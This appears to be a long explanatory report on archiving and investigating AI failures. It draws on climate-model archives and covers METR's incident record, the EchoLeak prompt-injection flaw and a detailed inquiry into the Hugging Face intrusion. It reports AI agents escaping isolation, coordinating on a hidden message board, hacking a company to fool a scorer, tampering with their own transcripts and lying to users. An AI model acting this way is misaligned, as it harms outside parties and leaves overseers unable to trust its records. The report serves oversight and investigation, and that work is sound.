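At least one copy of each dataset is supposed to stay at a site committed to keeping it, and other sites hold copies of whatever their users need most. Many researchers get the data from unofficial copies and never register with the federation, so its staff cannot warn them about mistakes. The system therefore links version and error information to the data themselves. As of 2018, most sites had little or no formal funding for running the archive, and volunteers were writing some of its critical software.

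Anyone can download CMIP's output. By January 2012, researchers had used the third-phase simulations in 595 publications, and the archive had more than 6,700 registered users, according to the National Research Council. Some users asked questions that the modelling groups had not set out to answer. In one new line of research, they reconstructed the family tree of climate models, which helps with diagnosis because an error that two related models share may come from code they both inherited. Others used the archive to estimate the uncertainty in climate projections, and Balaji and colleagues mention studies of health, agriculture and migration.

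The same approach can include learned models. *WP-MIP* (2026) compares learned, conventional and mixed models for weather forecasting. By July 2026, its archive held 42 sets of forecasts under an open licence and had a public tracker for data problems.

These archives store what the models produced, but not the reasons for their errors. Scientists who find a cause usually report it in a journal article, which the developers of other models may never read.

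### O'Loughlin's error repertoire

O’Loughlin proposes that climate modellers also keep an *error repertoire*, a term he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Mayo meant a list of mistakes that people have learned to expect. If a coffee maker once failed because its owner had forgotten the water, the owner can check the water next time. O'Loughlin also includes recognising an error by its usual effects, as when a driver whose car is using too much fuel checks the tyre pressure. His repertoire would contain:

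- a list of past errors and their sources, with how scientists detected each error, which output variables revealed it, what they did about it and how precisely they could locate it;
- guidelines for diagnosis in each kind of comparison, such as tests of a single model, of a global collection or of detailed regional models;
- errors that scientists expect, written down before they see the results.

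For example, scientists might record a prediction that a particular vegetation sub-model causes a particular bias. They would then compare models with and without the sub-model to each other and to observations. If the bias appeared equally in both groups, the prediction would have failed, and the scientists could not easily adjust their explanation afterwards.

Scientists already use such knowledge informally. In Bukovsky and colleagues' study of regional climate models, two global models projected more spring and summer rain over the southern Great Plains of the United States. Both used a type of convection sub-model that earlier research had found sets off convection too easily, and the team named this as the likely cause of the extra rain. The team could make this tentative diagnosis only because its members knew the earlier research.

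O'Loughlin concedes that there are reasons to doubt whether anyone could build a full repertoire. Each model is complex, knowledge of it is spread across a team, and the many models differ in unsystematic ways. He therefore suggests starting with three or four models from different institutions and involving their developers. The benefits would then probably be limited to those models, and such a small group would give a poor picture of the errors that other models might have.

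A climate modeller who heard the proposal asked whether to concentrate on errors with clear solutions or on important ones that are hard to understand or fix. O'Loughlin has no answer, and acknowledges that the money for a repertoire may not be available even if everyone agrees it would be valuable. He still expects interest in one, because scientists want to know why some recent models warm too much and have no agreed method for finding out.

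An archive for language models would go out of date faster, because companies often replace a model within months, but some entries should remain useful. In the ProbeAgent study, closely related agents shared failures more often than other agents did, so a developer could start by checking a new model for its predecessor's faults. Entries about training methods could also help other developers. For example, an entry might describe how a reward for a playful style taught a model to mention goblins.

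### What to report and what to keep

An archive needs evidence saved when the failure happened. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what an incident report should include and what companies should keep in case investigators ask for it. These companies include both developers and *deployers*, which offer an agent to users.

| Kind of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
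|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and of each other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| The system | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings that are not sensitive | Details of training, evaluations and safety measures, and a log of changes for each version |
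| Tools | Which tools the agent had, their versions, what they let it do and what access they required | What the agent did or tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, and any errors |

The logs should cover each component separately because the fault may lie outside the model. For example, a filter may have failed to stop a harmful output, or the harness may have garbled an instruction. The log of changes helps investigators check whether a recent update introduced the problem.

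Companies do not keep all their logs for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some business customers, developers stored nothing by default. An investigator who learns of a failure after six weeks may therefore find no logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest longer storage where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

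### What a rerun needs

A shared archive should contain the full transcript of each failure, including the system prompt and everything the tools returned. Investigators have to run a case again to do counterfactual tests, and even a good description isn't enough for that. With the transcript, they can restart the model partway through a run, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.

Investigators also need the state of the file system when the run began. The researchers who studied Kimi's workarounds could vary the number of type errors because they had the code library that contained them. An investigator with only the transcript would have to guess what was in files the model never opened.

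The model and the harness must be the same versions as in the incident. A newer model may no longer show the behaviour, and an update to the harness may have removed the cause. A developer that withdraws a model from its products would therefore have to keep a working copy.

Responses from outside services are the hardest part to preserve, because a web page may change or a shop may run out of an item. A good record includes each service's replies and, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, the state of each tool before, during and after its use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If investigators rerun the task with a changed prompt, the model may send a request that it did not send in the original run, so there will be no saved reply. Investigators then have to simulate the service, and they should record which replies were real.

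Even with all this, a rerun may turn out differently, so an archive should give the number of reruns and how often the failure recurred.

### Press reports and training logs

Public databases of AI incidents contain little of this evidence. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw on news articles, and AVID depends on public reports or voluntary submissions. These databases can show trends, such as which industries report the most incidents or which kinds of harm are common.

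Incident databases often use categories that are too broad for diagnosis. The AI Incident Database attributes offensive remarks by a Korean chatbot to "distributional bias", but Ezell and colleagues note that more information could show, for instance, whether the instructions to human raters had biased the training. They also cite Paeth and colleagues' example of two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A database might record both as collisions with similar injuries and technical causes, although engineers would have to fix different problems.

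The published training logs of the K2-Horizon models let outsiders count the spikes in each training run and see when they occurred, which nobody could do from press reports. But the logs end when training ends, so they do not show what happened to users. Few developers publish such logs. To connect a harmful answer with something that happened in training, an archive would need both training logs and reports of what happened to users for the same model, linked by its exact version.

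### METR's pooled record

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has pooled information from several competing companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether AI agents used inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how each company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was progressing.

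METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public report on all four. The companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They could also leave without public notice until they had approved the use of their information. METR says it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. The public report is therefore a better guide to the group than to any one company.

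METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions. METR collected them for the report and adds new ones as it finds them.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations of the companies' models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards (reports on new models) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, anonymously | 2 |

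METR scores each incident on *overreach*, how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and *deception*, what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* gives examples such as acquiring resources the agent was not supposed to have and lying to users. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within its task, and at the highest, it resists an active investigation or attempted shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 scored each incident within its level. Seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself, so a second grader from another company would be a useful check.

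Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None involved an agent effectively disabling its monitoring or erasing evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is a good reason to keep logs, but weak evidence that agents never erase evidence from them, because METR would be less likely to hear of such a case.

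The counts also don't measure how common these failures are. METR chose its 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts to cheat in its tests. Anthropic's system cards supplied nearly half the list, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail than the other companies. METR warns that many public accounts contain little information and that companies may have missed or withheld more serious incidents. Four companies gave METR unusual access, but they privately supplied only two of the 44 incidents.

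### A sample entry

The table below shows a possible entry for EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. It follows Ezell and colleagues' analysis and adds fields for a deciding test, a rerun and the status of the diagnosis.

| Field | What public information supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public register of security flaws | – |
| System | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Exact versions of the model and the software around it |
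| Symptom | Copilot could reveal confidential data without any action by the user | Logs of a run in which this happened |
| How people found it | Outside security researchers reported it to Microsoft | – |
| System factors | The software did not catch the malicious input or the harmful output | The design and limits of the defences |
| Contextual factors | Copilot could read an email that contained hidden instructions | Which kinds of email would cause the failure |
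| Cognitive error | Copilot either mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied | The model's reasoning text |
| Test to decide between them | None published. Investigators could ask a copy of the model whose instructions the email contains | Access to the same model version |
| Repair | Microsoft fixed the flaw | A log of what changed, and tests before and after |
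| Rerun | Not possible with public information alone | Full transcript, mailbox contents, harness and tool responses |
| Status | Plausible factors, but no tested cause | – |

The status field keeps readers from mistaking a plausible explanation for a diagnosis. It also has to be updated when an explanation changes. When Anthropic withdrew its explanation that its models had attacked real systems because they thought they were in a simulation, anyone who had copied it needed to know. An archive that followed CMIP's practice would keep the old explanation, mark it as withdrawn and link it to the new one.

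An AI archive would also need shared terms. METR classifies incidents by overreach and deception, Ezell and colleagues by type of cause, and the AI Incident Database by sector and harm. Even "failure rate" may mean the share of runs, answers or users affected. An archive could accept several classifications, but contributors would have to state in every entry what they had counted.

### Why organisations hold records back

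Logs may contain users' messages, files and account details. Removing names may not make users anonymous, because an unusual request can identify a person, but removing more may destroy evidence of the failure. Privacy laws and agreements with customers can also forbid a company from keeping or sharing the logs at all.

Training records contain trade secrets, which is why OpenAI withheld how much reinforcement learning it used even from its reviewer at Redwood. Companies also worry about legal liability. According to Ezell and colleagues, it is unclear how the law treats incident data, so a company that carefully documents a failure may be creating evidence against itself.

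A central archive would also attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that it had two security incidents earlier that year, including the theft of a key for using public models. It investigated with outside consultants and believes that nobody gained access to sensitive information. An archive with several companies' logs would be a more valuable target than METR, and its entries might describe weaknesses that other developers had not yet fixed.

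Publishing an archive's test tasks and solutions can also make later tests less reliable, because language models learn from public text. A later model may have seen the tasks in training and pass them while still having the fault. Transcripts of tests may also teach a model to recognise when someone is testing it. Conventional climate models hardly have this problem, since they do not learn from the archive of their past results. AIMIP dealt with a similar problem by keeping the last ten years of weather data out of training, but a language model's developer might collect a public test by accident. The archive's maintainers can keep some tasks private and write new ones that preserve the suspected cause of the failure.

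Different levels of access can meet many of these concerns. One possible arrangement builds on Ezell and colleagues' distinction between reporting and keeping:

| Who has access | What they can use |
|---|---|
| Anyone | The catalogue of failures, with symptoms, causes, tests, repairs and the status of each diagnosis |
| Approved researchers who have signed confidentiality agreements | Redacted transcripts, harness code, reconstructed files and private test tasks |
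| Investigators of a serious incident | Complete logs, training records and the model itself, at the developer's offices or through a secure interface |

The most sensitive material would stay with the developer, so a break-in at the archive would not expose it. But the developer could delete it or refuse to share it unless a contract or law prohibited this.

Restricting access also has drawbacks. Many of the people who found new uses for CMIP's data had no part in producing it, and a committee deciding whom to admit might not have thought of these people. Ezell and colleagues add that regulators with access to confidential records may lack the expertise to analyse them, and that the public may never learn what the regulators find. They suggest partial releases of data or regular reports on trends. If the public catalogue also listed the restricted records for each failure, an outside researcher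 with a new question would at least know what to ask for.

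## What could outside investigators establish about the Hugging Face incident?

In late July 2026, OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the records of a serious failure while its own staff were still trying to understand it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and, in unusual detail, their methods and possible mistakes.

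Earlier that month, OpenAI had been testing how well its models could break into software. It had turned off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

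At first, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. Three days later, OpenAI staff followed an alert about their own systems to files that the agents had stored elsewhere, which contained Hugging Face credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison listed the three documents then available to outsiders: a paper describing the test, Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's statement.

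### What the investigators could see

On 29 July, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

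The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site.

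| Visit | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the agents' message board; later about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | A first report, with doubts about what was missing |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, about 285 in all | Approximate times for the agents' actions, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
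| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had | A nearly complete record, and the discovery that agents had altered some transcripts |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. After piecing these together, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 different transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought.

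OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much this missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and could trace a quarter of them. For the third visit, it used a simple search to collect the transcripts of agents that had used the main board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 and the likely source of six more. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, though a sample of 100 can't rule out a share just under 95%.

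Other investigators could copy this check, because it tests a company's selection of evidence against a second record. But both records came from OpenAI, which copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to change its contents. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and they think major changes are unlikely. The check also starts from the board, so the figure of 700 would leave out any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

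The transcripts did not give the time of each action. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the actual time, for example in a reply from a server, and estimated the times in between. When they hid a known time and estimated it from the others, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The overall order of events is therefore fairly reliable, but the timing of a particular action may not be.

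### Using AI models to read the records

Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents of their own. In a typical search, the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up the results. The investigators ran 12 such searches on the full set. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages in total.

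To check the analysis agents' work, the investigators read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves, and sometimes had a second agent review the first one's conclusions. They also obtained 20 exact times from OpenAI to compare with their estimates. But passages were often hard to understand without a lot of context, and the agents' reports were hard to follow too. The investigators say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

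The investigators give several reasons for calling the agents unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and they did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the altered transcripts, and the later search designed to find them missed at least one known case.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second one, reviewing the case, said the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

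GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule this out. Repeating some of the searches with another developer's model might have exposed such a bias. OpenAI could have run an openly available model on its own computers to avoid sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

Some of the results also depend on how strictly the model applied a definition. The final search found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. The count of 700 attackers is probably more reliable than any count based on the agents' intentions, because joining an attack involves visible actions.

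The investigators think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But they say that without the agents, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

According to early accounts, the agents were looking for answers to a test. On 21 July, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the models had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions. On 29 July, Fortune wrote that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

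The inquiry concluded instead that the agents began looking for Hugging Face credentials to help them fool a scorer that they believed would check their work. To pass a task, an agent had to use a specified security flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of secret data. Within hours of starting the main message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that the scorer would go through their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Much of their joint work then went into finding a way to fool it. They hoped to use the credentials to find records of other test runs and learn from them how the scorer worked.

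The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up this kind of check, and according to the investigators, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

One piece of evidence is that by 10 July, the day before the attack, most messages on the board were about ways to fool the scorer. The investigators also had an analysis agent examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and list every reason it found.

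| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

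Nearly all the agents had both of the first two reasons, so these counts alone can't show which mattered more. The analysis agent judged that the main reason was the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%. If 15 of the 60 agents it classified under the scorer actually belonged in the second group, the two reasons would be about equally common. The investigators had no time to check its classifications carefully, and they say the two reasons were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want a transcript either for the solution in it or for what it revealed about the scoring.

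The order of events is stronger evidence, because agents that already had the flags did not need to break into Hugging Face to get them. A worked solution could still have helped them by showing them how to obtain the flag in the approved way, but many were already very confident that their task had no such solution. The early accounts were therefore probably incomplete rather than wrong.

The difference affects what a company should do to prevent another attack. If the company moved the answers out of reach, an agent trying to learn about the scorer would still have a reason to break in.

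The inquiry also contradicts the suggestion in Fortune's article of 29 July that the models might not have regarded what they did as cheating. Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their actions were unintended, and found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. This result came from samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried. A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack, and another objected to a plan to email a dataset's owner, which then went no further.

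These findings rely heavily on the agents' chains of thought, a kind of evidence that misled Anthropic about its own models' break-ins that summer. The messages on the board provide some independent support because they show which projects the agents worked on. But neither report describes a counterfactual test of the agents' motives. Investigators could, for example, have rebuilt the situation in a simulation, told some agents exactly how the scorer worked, and compared how often those agents attacked with how often the others did. Ideally, the investigators would have used the research model, but OpenAI had made it unavailable even to its own researchers. The inquiry's account of the motive is still the best supported one so far.

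### What the impossible tasks contributed

Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way, because the specified flaw gave an agent no route to the flag. It can be hard to establish whether a flaw can be exploited, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into as specified. Agents with such tasks searched widely for other ways to pass. The agent that started the main board had worked for hours before concluding that its task was impossible, and its first message asked others for ideas.

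OpenAI's figures support this explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

This comparison probably overstates the effect of the impossible tasks themselves. An agent with a hard task also tends to work longer, which gives it more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger allowances for reasoning were more likely to take part. A fairer test would give two groups of agents the same allowances but include impossible tasks for only one group. Neither report describes such a test.

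The impossible tasks were also not enough on their own to make agents use the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it spread them evenly across the tasks, more than 4,000 had a task that no model had ever solved. Only about 1,200 agents used the board. Other conditions mattered too, including the shared service, the large allowances and a research model trained to be highly persistent.

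The agents also seem to have followed one another's example. Of 533 agents active on the board in the hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined the attack. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Altered transcripts

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had altered parts of the record so that they misstated what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

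These cases make the transcripts weaker evidence. Investigators already treat a model's stated reasons with caution, but they usually accept the record of its actions as fact, which they could not always do here. Successful tampering might also leave no trace in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had hidden something important, there should also have been attempts that fell between the small experiments and a perfect cover-up, and they found none. The argument is reasonable, but their searches had missed some alterations, and many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

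The main findings do not depend on any one transcript. The board shows much of the agents' cooperation, and Hugging Face's account of when it cut off their access matches the transcripts. Claims about what one agent did at a given moment are less certain, and investigators should check them against a log that the agent could not access. Altered records may also become a problem in audits of other capable agents.

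OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts it gave the investigators, unless graders and monitors use different logs, and neither report settles whether they do.

### What the inquiry did not establish

The investigators did not examine how training had led to the behaviour, which was outside the agreed questions. An OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. The agreed questions also left out two topics that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

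The inquiry officially covered 26 June to 13 July. Fortune gave the dates as 7 to 13 July, which is close to what the inquiry covered in practice, because the investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July. OpenAI said that replacing the shared service on 6 July erased the messages on an earlier board. Its technical report says that it preserved the old system's storage, but the investigators saw no messages from it. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from this period. The inquiry also excluded the agents' break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

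Some events remain unexplained even within the agreed dates. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs, but they do not know what.

OpenAI's own report covers many of these gaps. Both reports came out on 26 August, and OpenAI says the outside inquiry informed its analysis. But the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

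| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Almost entirely 7–13 July | Mostly May to late July |
| Why the agents attacked | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to the test |
| Training | Not examined | Rewards reinforced cheating and misuse of systems |
| Earlier warnings | Mentioned only briefly | Alerts on 27 June and 5 July, with OpenAI's response |
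| Safeguards and repairs | Not examined | Changes to security, monitoring and training |

According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, when one left a note asking others to upload a file it could not reach. The research model was in training while this earlier board existed. OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from past training and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the model. In one of these runs, the agent tried increasingly often to probe systems it was not supposed to use. Unauthorised communication did not become much more common overall, but the serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

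OpenAI also gives an example of how training could have taught this. An agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. The example makes it plausible that training contributed to the incident, but a behaviour may become more common during training for several reasons. OpenAI describes no comparison run without the faulty rewards, and no outsider has checked its review.

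It is also unclear how general the behaviour is. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models generally tended to set up improvised message boards, and people have reported such boards in incidents with other companies' agents. Afterwards, OpenAI built a test of how often agents break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the agents used the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products. This suggests that such break-ins would be much rarer in ordinary use, but OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together and does not say how much each contributed.

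OpenAI's report is most informative about what its own staff knew, which an explanation based only on the agents' reasoning would leave out. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had failed, they found that agents had taken control of it. They blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the message board's significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

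### Were the terms acceptable?

OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, but it set the dates, and the questions needed its agreement. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It removed details about how it had trained and used the research model. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The private version contained more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

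OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and Wijk and colleagues responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis and tone of their report. Outsiders cannot compare the drafts, so they cannot tell whether the changes made the report more accurate or only more favorable to the company.

The investigators say they accepted this partly because they thought it very valuable for outsiders to begin work while a company was still investigating. METR also depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future. They admit that these concerns influenced their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

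This is a reasonable defence of taking part, and the investigators' openness lets readers allow for the conflict of interest. The conflict remains, though, because people who need a company's permission for their next inquiry have a reason to avoid offending that company.

The quality of the evidence also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. After the first visit, the investigators asked for a broader set of transcripts but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first accepted the offer because collecting everything would have taken substantial extra time. If it had not changed course, the report would have relied on transcripts that OpenAI later estimated contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and might not have mentioned the altered records. OpenAI later provided a much fuller set, though the published terms did not require it to. A public investigating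 body of the kind some people have proposed could have the power to demand one.

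## Who should run an investigation and decide what is published?

OpenAI largely set the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry, but other arrangements give a developer more or less control. A developer can investigate its own model or invite outsiders after an incident, as OpenAI did. It can also admit *embedded evaluators* before anything goes wrong. These are outside examiners who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. In aviation, a public body with legal powers investigates accidents whether or not the manufacturer agrees.

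| | Developer's own inquiry | Invited outside inquiry | Embedded evaluators | Public accident board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The developer | The developer, usually after an incident | The developer, before any incident | The board |
| Who sets the scope | The developer | Both sides, by agreement | Both sides, by agreement | The board |
| Access | All the records the company has kept | What the developer agrees to provide | Internal systems and staff, with exceptions | Whatever the law lets the board demand |
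| Who pays | The developer | The outsiders' donors, sometimes with free computing from the developer | Donors or the developer | Taxpayers |
| Who may redact | The developer | The developer, which may even have a veto | The developer, within agreed limits | The board, within legal limits |

### What a developer can find on its own

A developer can search far more records than outsiders could read. Before Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins in July 2026, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it left the search to an AI agent, which missed a group of transcripts from tests where models also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. They included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January.

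Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An outside team would struggle to search that many transcripts, but Claude was judging the behaviour of other Claude models. If outsiders read a random sample of the 9.2 million, they could estimate how much Claude's review had missed.

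Anthropic says that wanting to disclose the incidents promptly limited its first analysis, which produced an explanation the company later withdrew.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

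Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, such as training runs that reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

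To do this, they would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or test environments, and interview staff. They would also need to search the training data automatically to learn how often similar behaviour occurred in training. For an even more thorough investigation, METR suggests *ablation tests*, in which someone removes part of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to give the public basic facts sooner.

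By this standard, the Hugging Face inquiry was an early, narrow one, because the investigators neither ran the research model nor examined its training.

An investigation that looks only at models and training data may miss much of the explanation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It argues that accidents come from a combination of factors, may have no single root cause, and can happen even when every component works as intended. It is also sceptical of audits that focus on the model. Searching the training data could not explain, for instance, why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after they found the agents' message board.

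METR has also agreed to investigate the break-ins by Anthropic's models, including the fourth. According to Anthropic, METR will be able to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

METR does not appear to have published any findings from this investigation by late November 2026. Its public list of updates included none on 23 November, but the list may be incomplete because it also omits METR's Hugging Face report. METR published a long report about Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate.

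### Evaluators inside the company

METR and Redwood Research tried out embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

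OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so, so readers cannot tell whether anything important is missing. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards. They said they had not verified the fixes and that doing so would take another visit or a rerun of their tests. Both evaluators expected later evaluations to be more transparent.

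Anthropic offered METR better terms in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it has begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

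Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

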